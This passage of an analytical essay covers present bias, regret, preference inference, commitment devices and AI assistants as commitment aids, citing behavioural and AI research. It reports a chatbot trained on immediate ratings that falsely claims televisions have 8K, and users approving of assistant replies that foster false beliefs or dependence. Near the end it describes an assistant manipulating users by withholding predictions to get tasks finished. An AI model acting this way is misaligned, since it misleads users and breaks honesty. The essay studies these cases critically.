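The same researchers asked 69 students about their winter break. Students thinking about the break that had ended a week earlier mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni looking back 40 years had even stronger regrets about too much restraint.

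The studies were small and compared different people instead of following the same people over time. Participants in the first study also picked their own examples. People may well remember working through a friend's wedding five years ago, but few remember an ordinary evening at the office from that long ago. Even the highest average, 3.4, was below the middle of the scale.

### Asking people to imagine their regret

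In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) tested whether thinking about distant regret changes what people choose. Before a real lottery, 122 students chose between a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to a nightlife and entertainment magazine. Some first predicted which choice they would regret more, either the next day, in ten years or at some unspecified point in the future.

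| What the students considered first | Share choosing the magazine |
|---|---|
| Regret in ten years | 68% |
| Regret tomorrow | 34% |
| Regret at an unspecified time | 38% |
| Nothing | 40% |

The effect also appeared in what people bought. On a bus to a shopping mall, 57 people thought about whether they would regret buying an expensive item they liked or a cheaper, equally useful one. Among those who imagined how they would feel in ten years, 43 per cent of that day's purchases were things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26 per cent among those who imagined how they would feel the next day. In a third study, students who imagined looking back on Thanksgiving weekend from 40 years later spent an average of $134 on shopping, compared with $93 for those who imagined looking back a week later, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

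Keinan and Kivetz didn't go back after ten years to find out which students regretted their choice. Their results show that asking people about distant regret makes them choose pleasure more often, but not that those choices are better.

This means an assistant has no neutral way to ask a user to think ahead. Asking "How will you feel about this tomorrow?" is likely to favour work and saving, while asking "How will you feel about this in ten years?" is likely to favour the evening out. Leaving out the date doesn't help, because the students who weren't given one answered much like those who thought about tomorrow. To learn what a user would choose on reflection, an assistant should probably ask both questions and explain why.

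### Is regret evidence of a mistake?

Someone looking back after five years has lived with the result of staying in, but they can still misjudge the choice if they forget what they gained by it. Suppose the evening out was worth 6 units to the user but would have done 8 units of harm, because they had an exam in the morning. They were right to stay in, by 2 units. Five years later, they remember the missed evening as worth 5 and the threat to the exam as worth only 2, so they sincerely but wrongly regret staying in, believing it left them 3 units worse off.

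Keinan and Kivetz think that distance in time frees people from guilt and lets them see their lives as a whole. Their data fit another explanation equally well. If guilt about skipping work partly reflects real harm, people whose guilt has faded may have forgotten that harm. The benefits of restraint are also hard to trace. One night of study contributes a little to a degree, and the degree contributes to a career, but people looking back at a reunion don't credit their careers to that night.

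People looking back over decades may also be judging how good a story their life makes. In the lottery experiment, 48 per cent of the students who imagined regret in ten years cited memories, enjoyment or special experiences to explain their answers, compared with 6 per cent of those who imagined it the next day. Good memories are worth having, but a quiet evening's rest can also do a person good, even if they have forgotten it by the end of the month.

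The same doubts apply to regret about indulgence. On Saturday morning the pleasure is over, the user is tired and the guilt is fresh. If they now count only half of Friday's 6, the evening looks like a loss of 2 when it was a gain of 1. Much of the usual case against giving in to temptation relies on regrets like this one. Anyone who discounts the alumni's regrets because of nostalgia should be equally ready to discount Saturday's because of tiredness and fresh guilt.

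Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, argue that self-control doesn't require going without pleasure. They define a failure of self-control as a choice that violates a person's overriding long-term goals and that the person expects to regret. Cancelling a holiday can therefore be a failure of self-control, and eating a cake isn't always one. This definition gives an assistant a better standard than whether an activity is fun, but the regret a person expects depends on how far ahead they look.

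Regret is more convincing when it lasts. Keinan and Kivetz distinguish dilemmas, in which both options are worth having, from lapses, such as oversleeping or watching television late at night, in which the person already thinks one option is wrong. They suggest that guilt over a lapse may last, and that people who resist one don't feel they have missed out. They did not test this, but an assistant could reasonably give more weight to regret about late-night television that a user feels both the next day and a year later than to regret that has reversed.

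### When restraint is the wrong side to take

An assistant that always backs restraint will harm some users. If the user with β = 1.3 receives the same invitation every Friday and cancels every time, they lose 1 unit a week, or 52 a year, and the harm is hard to notice because each cancellation looks sensible by itself. The assistant should mention the Friday plan just as it would the Monday report, and if it records cancelled reports, it should record cancelled evenings too.

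Spending is harder to judge. Suppose a retired user with ample savings asks the assistant to cancel a trip they have wanted for years. They may be exercising too much self-control, but they may also be worried about the cost of care, or want to leave the money to their children. Low spending doesn't show which. The assistant could ask what the savings are for, and should be wary of praising the decision as prudent, especially since language models tend to advise people to save heavily.

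With a β above 1, the plan is still the better guide, because the Friday decision was the mistake. But the plan can also be wrong. Suppose a user thinks of evenings out as frivolous and, when planning the week, counts Friday's 6 as only 4. The evening seems worth 4 − 5 = −1, so they tell the assistant to keep Friday free for work. On Friday their friends call, they realise how much they would enjoy going out, and they ask the assistant to clear the evening of work. This request is right, because the evening out is actually worth 6 − 5 = 1.

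The assistant would not find this mistake by setting β to 1, because present bias did not cause it. It also couldn't identify the mistake from the two messages alone, since a present-biased user who wanted to escape a worthwhile evening's work would send the same ones. It could ask when the user last took a Friday off, and whether they were glad afterwards. If they have worked every Friday since the spring and can't say what the work was for, the assistant should question the plan as much as the request.

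## Inferring what a user wants from inconsistent behaviour

Suppose an assistant has managed a user's calendar for months, and its record shows that the user planned six Monday reports and cancelled four. Software that learns from choices would probably predict that this user prefers free Mondays, and might start clearing them in advance. That prediction relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. But a user who wants to write the reports and keeps giving in to the urge to put them off would leave the same record. The software would then be treating what that user wants at the moment of cancelling as what they want overall.

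### When longer use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this mistake to that of a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping somebody takes the bowl away. The paper models people scrolling through posts or videos on a platform whose owners want only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users, not from greed.

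Each user has an impulsive system, which corresponds to the momentary chooser, and a reflective system, which corresponds to the planner. After each item, the impulsive system produces an urge for another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on without considering whether to stop. The reflective system can still benefit from another item with probability q. Each item is worth v to it on average until it can no longer benefit, and nothing after that. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

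The reflective system therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until the impulsive system loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system foresees all this, and the user stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table uses illustrative values, with W = 1.

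| Videos on offer | p | q | v | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 1.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.875 | 1.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the three middle rows apart. Longer sessions are good for users when q rises and v stays the same, because each extra item adds v − W. They are bad for users when only p rises, because each extra item subtracts W and adds nothing. They can also be bad when q rises but v falls, as when someone has to watch a series of instructional videos because no short one exists. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the selection with the longest sessions is worse for users than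 the best one available, it has either a higher p or both a higher q and a lower v.

The last row would puzzle the platform's owners, because sessions keep getting longer as the videos get harder to stop watching, until the user suddenly quits. When only p changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing, which here is p = 0.75.

A higher p is not always harmful, since gripping videos are often better videos. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5, the user watches six items and gains 4, up from the original 3. As p rises above 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls.

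All these benefits go to the reflective system. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are adopting its point of view, but they don't argue that it holds the person's real preferences. They concede that one could instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Whether the reflective system deserves that authority is disputed, and the answer changes the results. If the impulsive system got enjoyment worth 1 from each of the three unwanted videos in the third row, counting that enjoyment would raise the user's benefit from 0 to 3.

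### Working backwards to goals and biases

Software can allow for a bias if its model of the user includes one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start with a large set of possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future and whether they are naive or sophisticated. For each possible person, they calculate how likely the observed choices would be, and then use Bayes' rule:

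P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

In their example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Unless she was acting largely at random, the most likely explanation is that she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them at close range. Beth avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated person would.

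The method can infer a preference that differs from the person's most frequent choice. When a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once, the model gave a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café. A version that assumed no time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points either way, so this isn't clear evidence that most people would agree with the model. Even if they did, that would show only that the model's inferences are somewhat like an onlooker's, not what the person on the map wanted. In another experiment, participants didn't know how much Alice knew about the shops. They were more likely to suggest that she hadn't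 known about the nearer branch, or that she preferred the second one, than that she had given in to temptation.

Beth's detour suggests that an assistant should look for steps users take to protect their plans. A user who leaves their games console at a friend's house on Sunday has taken trouble to protect Monday's report, and somebody who only disliked writing reports would have no reason to do that. That one act may be better evidence of what the user wants than several cancellations.

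People may also still be learning what works for them while the software observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the goals of someone whose choices start out poor and improve. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A user's choices on their first few Mondays with a new kind of report may therefore be a poor guide to what they want.

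### Two readings of the same cancellation

The cancelled Monday report has two possible explanations. The user may have present bias, as before, so that a report worth 8 to them counts as only 5.6 on Monday, with a β of 0.7, which is less than the 6 units of effort. Or they may have no present bias and the report really is worth only 5.6 to them, in which case they said on Sunday that they would write it because they wanted to sound reliable.

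The two readings call for opposite kinds of help. Without present bias, the first user would gain 2 by writing the report, and the second would lose 0.4. The assistant can't distinguish them by watching more Mondays, even if the effort varies from week to week, because both users write whenever the effort is below 5.6 and cancel whenever it is above. In advance, however, the first would sincerely agree to any task that took less than 8 units of effort, while the second would agree only to those that took less than 5.6. To use that difference, the assistant has to assume that the user means what they say on Sunday.

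Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a goal and a decision procedure, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that goal. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proof assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

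Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Here the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to a user who plans reports on Sundays and cancels them on Mondays, they would be:

- The user wants nothing, and just follows a fixed routine of planning and cancelling.
- The user wants exactly this, a planned report followed by a cancelled one, and achieves it perfectly.
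- The user wants the reverse, and always picks the worst available option.

None of these accounts takes much longer to describe than the behaviour itself. For every sensible account of the user, there is also a similarly simple one in which all their goals are reversed and they are consistently bad at pursuing them. An assistant that relied on simplicity alone to choose between accounts could work against everything the user cares about.

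How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it down, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones. Their first result, that any goal fits any behaviour, is more secure because it needs neither assumption.

They still think inference is possible, since people interpret one another's behaviour all the time and often agree. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation could supply. The method in the doughnut example works because it assumes that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly and err only in a few specified ways. The platform model works because it assumes from the start that the reflective system's preferences are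 the ones to serve. A developer who programs an assistant to treat any β below 1 as an error has likewise made a decision on the user's behalf, and should tell the user.

### Asking users and watching whether they return

Once the developers have settled on an assumption, they can look for evidence beyond users' choices. The simplest way is to ask users, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how much time people say they wanted to spend on a platform with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, the user wanted five videos and watched eight. The gap of three equals p/(1 − p), so p must be 0.75. A gap of zero would be a poor target, though, because a user who never visits has no gap either.

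Surveys can also show whether longer sessions leave users better off. If p and q are equal, about half of any extra time is unwanted, so longer sessions are better for users only when v is more than twice W. If p is higher than q, extra time beyond a certain session length always leaves users worse off.

But people can be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with an email, yet urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. The proposed explanation is that people give reasons that sound professional and underestimate how much they want to avoid effort. This study treats the choices as correct and the stated reasons as mistaken, whereas the platform model treats choices as unreliable. Each depends on a normative assumption of the kind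 Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Return visits are useful evidence because, in the platform model, the reflective system decides whether to visit. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the content is probably hard to stop watching and not worth much to them. Suggesting a break gives similar evidence during a session. A user who leaves as soon as the suggestion appears was probably staying only because of the impulsive system.

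Both tests are weaker for an assistant, because people may open it when their employer requires it or when their calendar is there. Returning can also be impulsive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. In the small share of conversations that showed severe dependence, some users kept coming back compulsively even though they had said they meant to act independently. A system that measured satisfaction only by return visits would count these users as satisfied.

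### Approval now and judgement later

Developers often train assistants on how people rate the assistants' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people rate an answer immediately, they have to guess how well it will turn out, and the answer itself can influence that guess. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated shoppers. A chatbot that could see the features of three products advised a shopper who could not. The shopper scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a feature they needed, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given only after a language model had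 simulated what happened after the purchase.

The shoppers' satisfaction rose during training with immediate ratings while their actual scores fell below zero, but both rose with later ratings. In one example, where a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of the three televisions had it, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues also report that later ratings led to better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants.

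This can help even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate. As long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. But these shoppers wanted 8K both before and after the purchase, and were just wrong about which television had it. The experiment therefore shows that later feedback can correct a false belief, but doesn't show that it can settle a disagreement between Sunday's user and Monday's.

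Real users' ratings show a related pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave higher than average approval to conversations that could lead them to believe false things, or to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, for example when someone sent a partner a message the assistant had written and then said "it wasn't me".

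The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so this does not show that users approved first and regretted it later. They also identified many of the second group partly by the regret those users expressed, so low ratings were to be expected. People who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A later rating therefore helps only if the user has found out what went wrong.

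Training doesn't automatically correct for this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with the help of a language model, collected up to 32 answers to each, and picked the best one using a standard preference model, which predicts the answers people will favour. This selection did not much change how often answers took over the user's judgement.

Ratings that people give later are also biased. In *Guidance Source Matters (2025)*, people working on a data analysis task rated how much they regretted relying on the guidance they were given. The median was 5 out of 7 when the guidance came from an AI, 2 when it came from an expert or a group of analysts, and 3.5 when they weren't told the source. Some of that regret may be about the source rather than the advice.

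A later rating can also undercount past effort. Suppose the assistant talked the user into writing the report on the Monday when their child was ill, at 12 units of effort for a benefit of 8. On Wednesday the report is done and the client is pleased. If the user now counts only half of Monday's effort, the evening seems to have been worth 8 − 6 = 2, and they thank the assistant for insisting. Training on such ratings would produce an assistant that pushes people too hard. How far ahead the question looks also matters, since people asked about regret in ten years gave different answers from those asked about regret the next day.

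| Signal | What it measures | Self it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and time spent | What the user does when the option is in front of them | Momentary chooser |
| Preferences stated in advance | What the user expects to want, or would like to be seen wanting | Planner |
| Return visits | Whether using the service seems worthwhile, or has become a habit | Planner, if the user returns deliberately |
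| Immediate ratings | How an answer feels before its consequences are known | Momentary chooser |
| Later ratings | How the outcome looks once the effort or pleasure is over | A later self, who no longer feels either |

If an assistant collects later ratings only after the user has cancelled a report, it will learn about the reports they wish they had written but not about the evenings they wish they had taken off. It should ask just as often after the Mondays when the user worked, and remind them what the evening was like, ideally using a note they made at the time.

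## Commitment devices: who takes them and what they do

A user who says on Sunday, "I'll want to cancel this tomorrow, so make it cost me something," is asking for a commitment device, which leaves the assistant with much less to infer. When economists offered such devices to savers, smokers and office workers, most people turned them down, and many who accepted did not keep to the plan.

### How large a penalty has to be

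On Monday, the user with β = 0.7 values writing the report at −0.4 and the evening off at 0. An immediate penalty for cancelling will get them to write the report if it is more than 0.4. If the penalty falls due on Tuesday, they count only 0.7 of it on Monday, so it has to be more than 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Delay matters more for people with stronger present bias. A user with β = 0.5 would need a penalty of more than 2 on Monday or more than 4 on Tuesday.

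If the penalty is large enough and the evening goes as expected, the user writes the report and never pays. As they see it on Sunday, they gain the full 8 − 6 = 2.

Hard devices block an option or attach a penalty to it. Soft devices, such as reminders and labelled savings accounts, do neither. In the beta-delta model, a reminder changes nothing unless the user had forgotten the report. In other models it can work, for example if seeing the plan again makes the user feel guilty about cancelling, and for this user 0.4 units of guilt would be enough.

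### Savings, cigarettes and data entry

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that restricted withdrawals, and 202 of them opened one. Clients chose either a date or an amount and could not withdraw money until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. The bank allowed exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but nobody used them in the first six months.

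Most clients also bought a soft device, a locked box for small daily deposits. Only the bank had the key, but Ashraf and colleagues point out that the box was easy to break, so the barrier was mostly psychological.

After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about four-fifths of their average starting balance. That figure includes people who turned the account down. A third group was visited and encouraged to save, but was not offered the account. The difference in average savings growth between the first and third groups was not statistically significant, although clients in the first group were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by over a fifth. The restriction probably helped some people, but the experiment doesn't show precisely how much it added to the encouragement.

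Half the accounts never received a second deposit. The device stopped people from withdrawing money but did nothing to make them deposit more, except for the 62 clients whose money was locked until they had saved an amount they chose. Only six of those clients reached their goal within the year. Still, few people seem to have regretted the restriction, since clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts with a date that matured.

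Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account. We would expect this if they knew about their present bias, but the researchers found no clear link among men.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher device on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed up paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave the whole balance to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 signed up. By the end, they had deposited an average of 553 pesos (about $11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes.

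Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test at six months. People knew the date of that test and could pass by not smoking for a few days beforehand, so Giné and colleagues gave everyone a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass that one. In the control group, between 9 and 15 per cent had quit, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. The offer therefore raised the quit rate by a third or more, which is a large effect for a method of quitting smoking.

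Yet 66 per cent of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. They had made about seven deposits on average, while those who passed had made 21. The larger stake may have helped people quit, or people who were already managing to quit may have felt safe paying in more. Two of the three researchers disclosed roles at stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

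The closest experiment to the Monday report ran for 13 months at a data entry firm in Mysore, India (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015, *Self-Control at Work*). It involved 102 full-time workers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. The workers normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered accurately. On some days they could set themselves a target, earning the usual rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. A worker with no self-control problem has no reason to set a target, because it can only lower their pay.

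Workers nevertheless set a target 36 per cent of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that doing so raised their output by 6 per cent, about as much as an 18 per cent increase in the rate of pay would. In the beta-delta model, that implies a β of at most about 0.85 (1/1.18) for these workers, close to the estimates from the transcription experiments.

The firm paid everyone weekly, and output was 8 per cent higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Workers whose output rose most towards payday were more likely to set targets, and this link grew stronger with experience, apparently because the workers who needed targets learned that targets suited them.

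Present bias should make targets more attractive the evening before, when the work is still some way off, but workers were just as likely to choose them on the morning itself. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers waited to see how bad their commute was and how fast the network was running before deciding. When these were less uncertain, workers did choose targets more often the evening before. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

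### When the penalty is too small

In the Indian experiment, a worker who chose badly lost half a day's piece-rate pay and could choose again soon. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied a device that lasted for months. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them a savings account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Clients chose their own penalty for falling behind, and the bank would give that money to charity. Twenty-seven per cent of those offered the account signed up.

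By the date people had set for their goal, the offer had raised average bank savings by 585 pesos. An account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested, raised them by 148 pesos. But 55 per cent of the clients with fixed deposits defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos in penalties, about a day's wage.

Eighty per cent had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John argues that many clients were partly naive, meaning they knew they needed a device but underestimated how strong it had to be. The Monday report shows how this can leave someone worse off than having no device. The four users in the table all have β = 0.7 but hold different beliefs about it. Each chooses the smallest immediate penalty they think will work.

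| β the user expects on Monday | Penalty chosen | What happens on Monday | Result by Sunday's reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.41 | Writes the report | +2 |
| 0.72 | 0.25 | Cancels and pays | −0.25 |
| 0.74 | 0.09 | Cancels and pays | −0.09 |
| 0.80 | None | Cancels | 0 |

A small mistake about β turns a gain of 2 into a loss. The user who is nearly right loses the most, because they choose the largest penalty that still fails to make them write the report. The most naive user thinks they will write the report anyway, so they lose nothing because they don't sign up.

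A much larger penalty would guard against a wrong forecast, but it could also make the user write the report when they should cancel. Suppose the user's child falls ill one Monday in ten, and the effort of writing the report then rises from 6 to 12. Cancelling is the right decision that evening. With a penalty of 5, the user would cancel and incur the penalty, which loses them an average of 0.5 units for each Monday they use the device. With a penalty above 6.4, they would write the report while their child was ill, which leaves them 4 units worse off than cancelling without a penalty.

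Such bad luck could also explain why so many savers defaulted. John thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason, because illness and lost income should interrupt savings plans at all stages, and almost all her clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. She found some support for two other explanations, overoptimism about income and conflict within the household. Clients in either situation would have needed a different savings plan, and a larger penalty would only have cost them more.

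### Why most people say no

Only 11 per cent of smokers and about a quarter of savers wanted a device, which may seem odd if present bias is common. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, attributes the low demand to naivety, uncertainty about the future and the loss of flexibility.

All three affect the Monday report. Suppose an app would make it impossible to cancel, and q is the chance that the child will be ill. For a sophisticated user with β = 0.7, the app brings a gain of 2 on a normal Monday and a loss of 4 when the child is ill, so on average it is worth

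2(1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q

They should refuse it if q is above one third. A naive user expects to write the report on normal Mondays without help. The app seems to them to be worth −4q, so they should refuse it however small q is.

A penalty leaves more flexibility than a complete block. With q = 0.4, the block has an average value of −0.4, while a penalty of 0.41 is worth 1.2 − 0.16 = 1.04, because the user can still cancel and pay when the child is ill. But people with stronger present bias need larger penalties, so they lose more when they are right to cancel. A sophisticated user with β = 0.3 needs a penalty of about 3.6. With q = 0.4, they would refuse it, because it would cost them 1.44 on average to gain 1.2. John proves a general version of this result. Among people who need a device and know it, those with the strongest bias may have the best reason to refuse one.

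Present bias can also delay signing. If q is 0.1, blocking cancellation is worth 1.4 on average, but on Sunday a user with β = 0.7 values it at 0.98. If setting up the app takes 1 unit of effort that day, they will put it off.

Take-up therefore doesn't show how many people have self-control problems or how many understand theirs. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues (2022) found that people who wanted to go to the gym more would accept contracts to go less as well as contracts to go more. Present bias can't explain wanting both, which suggests that some of the demand is noise. People may sign because they misunderstand the terms or find it awkward to refuse the person making the offer.

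This makes it harder to treat the 28 per cent who opened restricted savings accounts as a count of sophisticated people. The Indian results are more convincing because workers made the choice repeatedly with their own pay at stake. The link between their payday pattern and their use of targets grew stronger with experience, which would be unexpected if they had been choosing at random. Anyone offering a device could let people try it for a few weeks before they commit for longer.

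### Sellers who profit from naivety

Businesses may have little reason to sell better commitment devices. Ashraf and colleagues note that a bank may find a restricted account unprofitable if most of its customers don't realise they need one. A seller may also earn more from a customer's wrong forecast of their own behaviour than from correcting it.

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) shows how this works with a customer who spreads an income over three periods, scaled up here to $100 over three months. The customer has β = 0.5 and δ = 1 but believes their future β will be 1, and their satisfaction from each month's spending is the square root of the amount spent. A firm takes the whole income and gives back $29.60 in the first month. In the second month, the customer chooses between a patient baseline and a tempting alternative.

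| Option | Second month | Third month | Value the customer expects it to have | Value when they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient baseline | $0 | $185.20 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Tempting alternative | $29.60 | $8.60 | 8.4 | 6.9 |

In the first month, the customer is sure they will choose the baseline, so the contract looks as good as the best ordinary one. In the second month, they value the third month's money half as much, so they take the alternative. The firm never pays the $185.20. It pays out about $68 in total and keeps the other $32. If the firm cured the customer's present bias, it would have to pay the $185.20 and would lose heavily.

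When customers can hold out for the best offer, competition leaves firms with no profit in the model, and this customer ends up spending $44.40, $44.40 and $11.10. They still expect to be patient and still give in, but their satisfaction is only about 4 per cent lower than it would be with an equal split, which is best by the long-run criterion.

The loss shrinks as the contract gets longer. Each month the customer plans to start cutting back, then takes the alternative and postpones the lean month by another month. Only the last month is short of money, and it matters less in a longer contract. With the same average income, the loss in this example falls to about 1.2 per cent over ten months and 0.4 per cent over thirty. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that, when δ is below 1 and satisfaction has an upper limit, the total loss approaches zero as the number of periods grows. The loss doesn't vanish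 for sophisticated customers, because the result depends on customers mispredicting their own choices.

If a firm has the power to set the terms, a long contract still avoids waste, but the firm takes the benefit and leaves the customer worse off than if they had refused. The loss also persists when firms don't know how biased each customer is, or when customers can sign with several firms at once, as people do with credit cards.

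The loss also persists in contracts about effort, which are the closest to the Monday report. There, the firm's baseline requires all the work to be done soon, and the customer keeps postponing part of it to the next period. Making the contract longer doesn't remove the loss, because the customer's present bias affects how they spread the work over the whole contract.

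## AI assistants as commitment devices

The restricted accounts in the Philippines had fixed terms, and the bank made exceptions only for a few documented emergencies. An AI assistant can ask what has happened before it applies a rule. It can also do part of the work, split a task into smaller pieces and reply when the user argues. These abilities could make an assistant a better commitment device than a locked account, but an assistant that considers the user's reasons is also easier to persuade to make an exception.

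In the Monday report example, if the child is ill one Monday in ten, an app that makes cancelling impossible is worth 1.4 on average. An assistant that always recognised a real emergency would be worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, because it would avoid the loss of 4 when the child is ill. Now suppose the user tries an excuse every normal Monday, and the assistant accepts one false excuse in five and rejects one true one in ten. It is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.4, the same as the app. But if the child is ill four Mondays in ten, the app loses the user 0.4 on average, while the same assistant gains them 0.8. Even imperfect judgement therefore helps people whose weeks are hard to predict.

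### Planning a task one step at a time

Kleinberg and Oren's task graph shows what an assistant might change about the task itself. Each point in the graph is a stage of progress, such as "one part written", and each arrow is a step that takes some effort. At every point, the person compares all the routes to the end, and picks the one with the lowest

effort of the next step + β × (effort of all later steps)

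They take that step if the total is no more than β times the final reward, and otherwise they quit. At the next point they recalculate and may change their mind. The person in the model is naive, so they never expect to change it.

In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. The reward for finishing the course is 16, which a student with β = 0.5 values at 8.

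| Week | Neither project | One project | Both projects | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 | 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 | 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 | 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 | Neither |
| 3 | Too late | Too late | 9 | Quits, because 9 is more than 8 |

In the first week, the student plans to do one project in the second week and one in the third. In the second week, the student slightly prefers to leave both until the third. By then, the reward no longer seems worth the remaining work.

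Requiring one project by the end of week 2 prevents this. The student can no longer do nothing in the second week, so they do one project (6 is less than 8) and then the other (4 is less than 8). They put in 9 units of effort for a reward of 16. The rule doesn't increase the reward and works only by removing an option.

Moving part of the reward can have the same effect. Suppose 2 of the 16 units depend on finishing one project by the end of week 2. That week, doing a project is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the student and waiting is worth 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, so they do the project. But if 9 of the 16 units came early, the other 7 would count as only 3.5 in the last week, less than the 4 units of effort remaining, so the student would collect the early reward and quit.

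An assistant can also split up a step. In the earlier example of a project with steps of 1 and 4 and a reward of 7, a person with β = 0.5 gave up after the first step. If the assistant divides the second step into two evenings of 2 units each, the remaining work feels like 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is less than the discounted reward of 3.5. The person then finishes the project and ends up 2 units better off instead of 1 unit worse off.

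Sometimes a person will finish a task only if the assistant offers an option they will never take. Suppose the reward is 14, β is 0.5 and the first step takes 3 units of effort. The user can then finish in one session of 7.5 units or in two sessions of 2 and 6.5. At the start, the single session makes the whole task seem to take 3 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 6.75 units, which is less than the discounted reward of 7, so the user begins. After the first step, the single session takes 7.5 units, which is too much, but the two sessions seem to take only 2 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.25, so the user chooses those and finishes. If the assistant had listed only the two sessions, the whole task would have seemed to take 7.25 units at the start, and the user would never have begun.

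An assistant built to maximise finished tasks would therefore have a reason to list the single session and withhold its prediction. Drafting an outline would be more honest, and it would reduce the first step to 2.5, which is enough to get the user started with only the two sessions on the list.

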